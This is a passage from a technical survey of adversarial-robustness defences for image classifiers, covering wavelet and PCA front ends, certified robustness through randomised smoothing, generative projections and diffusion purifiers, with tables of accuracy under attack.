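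| Attack | No front end | Front end keeping 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Semi-white-box | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box | 0% | 94.62% |

Unlike the PCA defences, the front end didn't reduce accuracy on clean digits. The attacker's knowledge also made little difference (2.7 percentage points).

The wavelet in this experiment, Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7, doesn't quite meet the theory's assumptions because its patterns aren't exactly perpendicular. A longer paper, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), uses a wavelet whose patterns are exactly perpendicular. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, both attacks reduced the undefended SVM's accuracy to 0.25%. With the front end, accuracy was 98.37% under the semi-white-box attack and 95.37% under the white-box attack.

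The white-box attack isn't the strongest possible, because it targets only the patterns that the front end keeps for the clean image. When Marzi and colleagues kept a larger share of the coefficients, it did less damage than the semi-white-box attack. An optimal white-box attack would do at least as much damage, because an attacker who knows about the front end can always ignore it and use the semi-white-box attack. They explained that the perturbation had changed which coefficients the front end kept, so the attack targeted the wrong subspace. They said iterative attacks would do better in this case, but didn't pursue them because keeping so many coefficients gives too little protection to be useful.

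Gopalakrishnan and colleagues later ran such an attack. It computes a perturbation, checks which coefficients the front end now keeps, computes a new perturbation for those, and repeats. As expected, it did more damage than the original white-box attack when the allowed perturbation or the number of kept coefficients was large. Even this attack isn't designed to exploit the jump that occurs when one coefficient replaces another among those kept, so these figures may overstate the SVM's robustness.

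### Whether the experiment supports the small-margin theorem

Nar and colleagues argued that projecting the inputs amounts to lowering the dimension of the input space and should therefore make a small margin less likely. The results of Marzi and colleagues are compatible with this, but would look much the same if the margin theorem were false.

The theorem concerns cross-entropy training, but Marzi and colleagues used an SVM. The SVM's accuracy still fell to 0% under attack, so a classifier can be fragile without cross-entropy training.

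The attack also used a different measure of distance. A budget of 0.25 on the −1 to 1 scale is 0.125 on the 0 to 1 scale, and across 784 pixels it allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 3.5. Such an attack can succeed even when the ℓ2 margin is fairly large, because its many small changes add up. Marzi and colleagues gave the same explanation for the fragility of linear classifiers.

Finally, the theorem assumes that all the training data, or at least all the support vectors, lie in one affine subspace, and images with few nonzero coefficients need not. In the four-pixel example, every image with two nonzero coefficients lies in some plane, but such images together span all four dimensions. There are then no off-subspace directions to which the theorem could apply, and the front end hasn't lowered the dimension of the input space.

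To test directly whether the bias effect explains why projections help, one could train two linear classifiers on the same digits, one as an SVM and one with cross-entropy, and put the same fixed projection in front of both. If the explanation is right, the projection should increase the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary more for the cross-entropy classifier than for the SVM.

### From linear classifiers to networks

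The damage formulas also apply to a ReLU network, with its gradient in place of w, when the perturbation is too small to switch any neuron on or off. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for large inputs and random weights, a sufficiently small perturbation switches almost none of the first-layer neurons. They also used this linear approximation to design attacks. For each wrong class, they computed the perturbation that most increases that class's output relative to the correct class's output, then used the perturbation that did the most damage.

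*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper, tested the front end on a four-layer convolutional network that classified all ten digits. Each attack took only one step, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. Without the front end, the attack reduced accuracy from 99.38% to 8.87%. With a front end that kept 3% of the coefficients, accuracy was 88.76% under the semi-white-box attack and 84.04% under the white-box attack.

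The longer paper used stronger attacks and a smaller budget, 0.2. The front end kept 3.5% of the coefficients, or about 27. All the attacks were white-box, and the table gives the accuracy under the most damaging version of each.

| Attack | No front end | Front end keeping 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| One step, most damaging class | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Many gradient steps | 6.34% | 74.97% |
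| Many gradient steps with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD with 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The front end reduced clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. But the network kept 84% accuracy against the one-step attacks in the workshop paper and only 61% here, even though the attack budget was smaller, so the one-step attacks had greatly overstated the defence's strength. Random starts alone lowered accuracy from about 75% to 61%. An attack that depends so heavily on its starting point is probably still missing some adversarial examples.

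Tracking which coefficients were kept also helped the attacker. Accuracy under PGD was 64.62% when the attack computed gradients as if the front end changed nothing, 65.48% when it used the projection onto the kept patterns, and 61.04% when it kept updating that projection.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also examined how often attacks changed which coefficients were kept. For most images, the sets kept before and after the attack largely overlapped. The overlap was almost the same whether the defence failed or succeeded, so changes in the kept set don't seem to be the usual cause of failure.

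Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.92%, but 94.18% of the resulting images exceeded the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. This is weak evidence about ℓ∞ robustness, because the attack wasn't designed to keep each pixel's change small. It does show that a gradient-based search can get past the front end without an ℓ∞ limit.

These results are better than those for PCA, which didn't make Carlini and Wagner's convolutional network any harder to fool. But the two tests used different measures, and localised wavelets are better suited than principal components to defending against ℓ∞ attacks. The wavelet front end is also harder to attack with gradient methods because its output is discontinuous, so some of its apparent advantage may come from weak attacks.

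Even an ideal top-K front end lets through any perturbation along the patterns it keeps. To prevent this, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) also rounds every surviving coefficient to +1 or −1. A small change to a large coefficient then has no effect, but the classifier loses all information about the coefficient's size. This front end uses a larger set of patterns for small image patches instead of a fixed wavelet basis, and it needs only clean images for training.

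An earlier defence, *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2018), rebuilds images from a few learned patterns. Its accuracy under attack depends heavily on which part is attacked. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack on the rebuilt image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.08 left 62.5% accuracy, compared with 50.2% without the defence. An attack on the coefficients of the patterns left only 25.2% with half that budget. The paper calls the method "extremely susceptible" to white-box attacks on ImageNet.

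### The 2020 adaptive evaluation

An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) built such attacks against thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They didn't test the wavelet front end, but two of the defences they did test resemble it.

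In 2018, Bafna and colleagues proposed the robust sparse Fourier transform as a defence against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount. It keeps the largest coefficients of an image's cosine transform, which represents the image with waves instead of localised wavelets, and reconstructs an image from them over several rounds. Bafna and colleagues claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this from the start, because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to change which digit people see.

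The original evaluation was a semi-white-box test, which made adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and then passed them through the front end. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a standard attack on the front end and classifier together. They needed no special technique, since every step of the front end already had a usable gradient. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the front end gave no measurable protection.

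The other related defence was *ME-Net* (2019), which reported better robustness than any earlier method on several datasets. It treats an image as a matrix, randomly deletes a large share of its pixels, and fills them in by assuming that the matrix has low rank. Like the wavelet front end, it gives each image its own low-dimensional description. The paper already included tests against adaptive attacks.

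Tramèr and colleagues repeated the strongest of those attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They then changed only the gradient, averaging it at each step over 40 random choices of deleted pixels so that the perturbation would work for most choices and not just one. The table gives accuracy before and after this change for one version of the defence, which fills in the deleted pixels by singular value thresholding.

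| Training | Original attack | Averaged over deleted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 32% |

The same kind of network reaches more than 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so adding *ME-Net* made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst perturbations. A second version of the defence, which fills in pixels by a different low-rank method, kept 13% accuracy under the stronger attack.

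They also checked where the remaining 15% came from. Singular value thresholding left CIFAR-10 images almost unchanged, with the deleted pixels still missing. When they attacked the classifier without the front end, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. The low-rank step therefore contributed little, and most of the small benefit came from training on images with missing pixels.

### Newer tests of image compression

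JPEG compression is closely related to the wavelet front end. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block by cosine patterns, and rounds the coefficients so that many small ones become zero. Newer compression methods use neural networks to decide what to discard. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) found that two of these newer methods reduced clean accuracy less than JPEG did, and that compressing an image repeatedly strengthened the defence. White-box attacks weakened all of these defences, because an attacker can compute or approximate gradients through the compression.

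Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested compression more severely on ImageNet photographs. They tried several adaptive attacks on each defence and reported the result of the most effective one. Some of the compression methods reconstruct an image as accurately as possible, while others are trained to make the result look realistic, partly by inventing plausible detail such as the texture of leaves. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable level of realism. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 for three ℓ∞ budgets.

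| Compression | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

JPEG compression gave almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255. The comparison with the wavelet front end isn't exact, because these networks hadn't been retrained on compressed images and the ones behind the front end had. But the result does show that discarding small coefficients isn't enough to protect an ordinary network on photographs.

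Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes an image harder to attack, because the result stays close to natural images and the invented detail obscures the perturbation. They also report that the advantage doesn't come from misleading gradients. Their attacks used ten steps by default, so longer attacks might lower the 21% figure. A defence that adds detail to an image works quite differently from a projection.

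Compressing images before the attack can also make a network more vulnerable. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change an image after compression, so that nothing filters the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack left a ResNet-18 network with 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed images and 8.5% on JPEG-compressed ones. PCA compression had a tiny effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a similar attack was 18.7% without it and 18.1% with it.

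Evans and colleagues attribute the extra damage to smaller output margins on compressed images. In a supporting proposition, they give the output margin divided by a Lipschitz constant as an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but it is a lower bound. Their measurements don't depend on this proposition. The measurements concern images that an attacker can alter after compression, whereas a front end compresses whatever the attacker submits.

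## Subspaces chosen for provable robustness, and data that no single subspace fits

A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attack, and a stronger attack may lower it. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a given distance of an input can change its predicted label. Projections can help with certificates because they limit how far an attacker can move the classifier's input.

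### A radius within which the label cannot change

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, repeats this many times, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Let p₁ be the probability of that label under the noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation of Euclidean length below

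(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can then change the smoothed classifier's label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is about −2. With σ = 0.25 and these two probabilities, the certified radius is 0.5.

A linear classifier with two classes shows where the formula comes from. If x lies at distance r from the boundary, noise moves it across only when the noise component towards the boundary exceeds r, so the correct label has probability Φ(r/σ). Solving for r gives σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which matches the formula when p₂ = 1 − p₁. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other classifier with the same probabilities does worse than this linear one.

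The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with at least that certified radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack of that size, and the true figure may be much higher.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes images harder to classify. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues used a projection to ease this trade-off in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020). Noise has a length of about σ√n in n coordinates, but only about σ√r within an r-dimensional subspace. If images lie near such a subspace, noise confined to it can be √(n/r) times as strong in each direction with the same overall length.

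In practice this means adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the image and then projecting, because projected Gaussian noise is Gaussian noise within the subspace. The result is a smoothed version of f(Px), so the usual certificate applies to the original image.

Awasthi and colleagues projected each 1,024-pixel colour channel of CIFAR-10 onto 200 principal components. For the same total length, the noise could then be 2.26 times as strong in each direction as in the method they compared with, but half that strength worked best. The noise they used was therefore only 13% stronger in each direction, and its total length was half as great.

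They trained the smoothed network on adversarial examples, as the other method did. Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at an ℓ2 radius of 1, theirs labelled about 65% of clean images correctly, compared with about 50% without the projection. At very small radii, the method without projection did better because PCA had reduced accuracy somewhat.

### How long an ℓ∞ perturbation can be after projection

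An ℓ∞ perturbation z reaches the classifier as Pz, so a certificate against it depends on how long Pz can be. The ∞→2 norm of P measures this:

‖P‖∞→2 = the largest ‖Pz‖₂ over all z whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

If f(Px) has a certified ℓ2 radius R at some input, its ℓ∞ radius there is at least R/‖P‖∞→2. This is because the perturbations z and Pz have the same effect on the classifier, and if z has ℓ∞ norm at most ε, then Pz has ℓ2 norm at most ε‖P‖∞→2.

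Without a projection the norm is √n, the length of a vector whose coordinates are all ±1. For an r-dimensional subspace it lies between √r and √n, and it equals √r if the subspace is spanned by r of the coordinate axes. Low dimension alone doesn't make the norm small, because even a single line can reach √n. The line through (1, 1, …, 1) does, since projecting that perturbation onto the line doesn't shorten it.

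This is awkward for photographs, whose overall brightness varies widely. Brightening every pixel equally moves the image along (1, 1, …, 1), and any subspace of pixel space that contains this direction has a norm of √n. Awasthi and colleagues instead described images by their cosine coefficients, which makes overall brightness a single coordinate.

They looked for a subspace of dimension k that keeps two quantities small: the norm ‖P‖∞→2, and the reconstruction error ‖A − PA‖², which is the total squared distance between the training images A and their projections. Finding the best subspace exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they used a heuristic:

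1. Take the first r ordinary principal components, for some r up to k.
2. Remove what these components explain, and run sparse PCA on the rest to find k − r more.
3. Compute an upper bound on the norm of the combined projection.
4. Repeat for other values of r, and keep the subspace with the lowest bound among those whose reconstruction error is acceptable.

Step 3 is itself hard. The squared norm is the largest value of zᵀPz when every coordinate of z lies between −1 and 1, and an ordinary search for that maximum could stop too low, which would make the certificate invalid. Awasthi and colleagues instead assign each coordinate a positive weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to n, and find the smallest λ for which

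zᵀPz ≤ λ Σαᵢzᵢ² for every z.

This needs only one eigenvalue computation. Since no zᵢ² exceeds 1, the right-hand side is at most λn, so √(λn) is a valid upper bound on the norm whatever the weights. Equal weights give λ = 1 and the uninformative bound √n. The algorithm then raises the weights of coordinates where the maximising z exceeds 1 in absolute value, and repeats. With enough repetitions, the bound is at most about 25% above the true norm. On random matrices with 4,500 rows, the algorithm took 519 seconds, while a commercial solver took 5,580.

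For the line through (2, 1, 1, 1), where projecting made an ℓ∞ attack easier, equal weights give a bound of 2. The weights (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) give λ = 25/28 and a bound of 1.89, which is the exact norm. Projecting raises the certified ℓ∞ distance from 2t/2 = t to 2.65t/1.89 = 1.4t because the proof becomes tighter. The classifier becomes less robust, however, as the true distance falls from 2t to 1.4t.

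On CIFAR-10, with 200 dimensions per colour channel (600 in total), the heuristic found a projection with a norm of at most 30.22. The norm is 55.42 without a projection, and the theoretical minimum for 600 dimensions is 24.5. The reconstruction error was at most 3.45% of the data's total squared length. With this projection, an ℓ2 radius of 1 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. Certified accuracy was significantly higher with the projection across a range of training settings. The approach also suits recorded speech. For frames of 1,200 numbers, projections onto 200 dimensions had norms between 21 and 25, compared with 34.6 without a projection, and an error of about 5%.

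These ℓ∞ radii limit the change to each cosine coefficient, rather than to each pixel as is usual. Brightening every pixel of one channel by 8/255 changes that channel's brightness coefficient by 1, about 30 times the certified 0.033, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Awasthi and colleagues defend their measure by showing that a large change to a few coefficients is visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09, but this uniform brightening is hard to see.

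Steunou and colleagues use the same norm to extend their argument for sparse PCA from linear classifiers to networks. If a network's output changes at most L times as much as its input, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the output by at most εL‖W‖∞→2, where W computes the reduced coordinates. But sparse components don't automatically make this norm small. Suppose 20 components each spread their weight evenly over 39 pixels of an MNIST digit, with no pixel in common. An attacker can shift all 20 coordinates at once by ε√39 each, a total change of length 27.9ε, compared with 28ε without projection. Sparsity helps much more when many pixels appear in none of the components.

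### Certified regions that extend off the subspace

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also projected images onto principal components and smoothed within the subspace, but they described the certified region more fully. If smoothing certifies a radius R for the projected image, the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with

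‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R,

where the columns of U span the subspace. Only the part of δ within the subspace counts. In three dimensions, with a plane as the subspace, the region is a cylinder: a disc of radius R in the plane, extended without limit in both perpendicular directions.

They compared this region with the ball that ordinary smoothing certifies by measuring volume inside the cube of allowed images. For d inputs and a k-dimensional subspace, they proved that the volume is at least

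V(R) × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−k),

where V(R) is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R. The number t depends on the image. It measures how close to the centre of the cube one can get from the image by moving only in off-subspace directions. The second factor comes from a theorem that a slice through the centre of a unit cube, of whatever dimension, always has a volume of at least 1 in that dimension.

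The table gives their median volumes for CIFAR-10, with 450 components, and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 150 components. The last column, calculated for this reference, gives the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball with each volume.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without attack | Median certified volume | Radius of equivalent ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 0.50 |
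| CIFAR-10 | Projection and smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 1.24 |
| SVHN | Smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ | 0.54 |
| SVHN | Projection and smoothing | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ | 4.1 |

The CIFAR-10 volume grew by 1,202 orders of magnitude, but volume in 3,072 dimensions scales with the 3,072nd power of length. A ball's volume would grow by the same factor if its radius increased about 2.5-fold.

Even that overstates the gain against a worst-case attack. The certified region still ends at distance R from the image in directions along the subspace, and an attacker can choose those directions. Pfrommer and colleagues found that R was very similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing. All the extra volume comes from longer perturbations off the subspace.

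The reported volume barely depends on R. The lower bound rises with R at first and then falls, so Pfrommer and colleagues cap R at k(1 − 2t)/(2d). With 450 components and t = 0.4, which they consider typical, the cap is about 0.015. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.015 would therefore get the same volume as one with a radius of 0.5.

Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network using only directions outside the subspace, meaning those left over after the leading components had accounted for 99% of the variance. The attack worked, and it was far more effective than random noise. But it needed about four times the ℓ∞ budget of an unrestricted attack for a similar success rate, even though it could use about 2,450 of the 3,072 directions. Part of that gap may come from the search, which took 5 steps instead of 40. The network had also trained on noisy images, which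 may have made it less sensitive in the directions the attack used.

Another test limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation's component within the subspace and, separately, the perturbation's overall size. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Limit within the subspace | Smoothing, budget 8/255 | Smoothing, budget 32/255 | Projection and smoothing, either budget |
|---|---|---|---|
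| 0 | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, projection adds between one and four percentage points. It adds much more at 32/255, where the attacker can move an image further off the subspace. Neither method is very robust once the attacker can move an image a distance of 1 within the subspace.

### Data on several subspaces

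Suppose one class lies on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical axis. Each class is one-dimensional, but together they span the plane, so any projection that removes a direction loses information. Projecting onto the horizontal axis, for example, would move the whole second class to the origin.

A robust classifier can still exist for such data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that robustness requires data to be concentrated in a tiny part of the input space. If a classifier's error is at most δ under every ℓ2 attack of length ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a set whose volume is of order e^(−nε), where n is the number of inputs. When the classes are equally common, a similar result holds for every class.

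Their proof uses the fact that shrinking a high-dimensional region slightly removes most of its volume. An image that withstands every attack of length ε must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. If that region is an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, reducing the radius by ε leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻³⁶.

Concentration alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Let Sₖ be the small set that holds nearly all of class k, and suppose that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of another class's set. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under attacks of length ε. Roughly, it assigns a point to class k if the point is within ε of Sₖ and not within ε of any other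 class's set.

The two axes meet this condition except near the origin, where they cross. If points are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on each axis, a perturbation of length up to 0.05 puts about 10% of them at risk and can't change the label of the rest.

Low-dimensional data therefore don't force a classifier to be fragile. This is consistent with the evidence that ordinary training puts boundaries too close to such data, because Pal and colleagues prove only that a good classifier exists and don't show in general how to find one.

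For data on several linear subspaces, they do construct one. It rebuilds the input x from a few training images s₁, s₂, … by minimising

Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2)‖x − Σcᵢsᵢ‖²,

where the first term keeps most of the coefficients cᵢ at zero. An equivalent form of the problem finds the point closest to λx among all d with |sᵢ·d| ≤ 1 for every i. These points form a polyhedron whose faces correspond to training images. The classifier finds the face that contains the closest point and returns the majority label of the training images that define it.

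With one training point from each axis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 2, the polyhedron is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). For x = (1, 0), the closest point of the square to λx = (2, 0) is (1, 0). This point is on the right-hand side, so the classifier returns the horizontal class. It does the same for every input whose first coordinate is above 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The certified region is therefore an unbounded strip rather than a ball, and an attacker can move the input any distance to the right without changing the label.

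On MNIST digits scaled to length 1, the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.06. Pal and colleagues then attacked the smoothed network while keeping each attacked image inside their classifier's certified region for that digit. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a perturbation length of about 0.4. This comparison favours their method by design, because their classifier's labels can't change inside those regions. They also found perturbations that smoothing certifies and their method doesn't, and they combined the two methods.

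### Projecting onto what a generative model can produce

If images lie near a curved set, a generative model can approximate it. Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z, called a code, into a realistic image. For each input x, it runs gradient descent from several random codes to minimise

‖G(z) − x‖²,

and passes the resulting image G(z) to the classifier in place of x. If the generator were the linear map Uz, the best code would be Uᵀx and the image would be UUᵀx = Px. Linear projection is thus a special case.

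A curved set lacks some of the guarantees of a flat one. A linear projection never increases the distance between two inputs, but moving them to their nearest points on a curved set can. On a circle of radius 1, moving an input from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0) moves the nearest point from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so a change of 0.02 becomes a change of 2. For inputs close to the circle, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the nearest point. The search for a code can also stop at a poor solution, and the generator may be unable to reproduce details needed for classification.

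Neither kind of projection helps if the decision boundary runs close to the data within the set being projected onto. The Robust Manifold Defense addresses this weakness by searching for two codes, z and z′, whose generated images are close together but get different labels. Projection leaves both images unchanged because they already lie in the generator's set. The method then trains the classifier on such pairs, a form of adversarial training restricted to generated images.

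In Lo and colleagues' PCA defence for novelty detection, an encoder network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. One linear projection then reduces each vector to a single number, and a second compresses the resulting grid. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole defence. Computing gradients is much harder when the front end has to run a search.

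Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to the input rather than looking for a nearest point. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, then turns the result back into a clean-looking image. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, but too little may leave the perturbation intact, and too much destroys the content of the image. In one comparison in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), a purifier with a higher noise setting was less accurate on clean images (89.23% versus 91.38%) but more accurate under attack (81.56% versus 77.62%).

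A linear projection removes the part of a perturbation that lies outside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Diffusion purifiers are less predictable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how several purifiers respond to local changes and found that they mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation and seldom restore the clean image.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

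Testing a diffusion purifier is difficult because its output is random and its gradient passes through up to several hundred steps. A common shortcut runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that this shortcut works against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image only slightly, but is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

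Simple front ends do badly against attacks designed for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested front ends for AI agents that read web-shop pages. On 60 pages, such attacks reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, originally scored 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with approximate gradients. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its accuracy was 45.83% when the same defence was later tested with a better method.

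*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification* also tested purifiers against AdvDiff, which uses a diffusion model to generate adversarial images instead of adding a small perturbation to an existing image. DiffPure's accuracy was 21.56%, three other purifiers reached between 23% and 27%, and the paper's method reached up to 37.66%. These figures aren't comparable with the 45.83%, because AdvDiff doesn't have to stay within a fixed distance of a real image.

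Researchers now try to account for the randomness in their tests. *NADD* (2026) averages the attack's gradient over 20 random runs of the purifier, which takes so much computation that it measures accuracy under attack on only 512 test images. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between purifiers could be due to chance.

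Räber and colleagues ran two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first used a separate network to approximate the purifier's gradient. With a budget of 8/255, it left accuracy at 69% on 100 images, no better for the attacker than adding random noise. The second ran 100 PGD steps on 64 images and succeeded, but took two days on two large graphics processors. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attack would have concluded that the purifier was robust.
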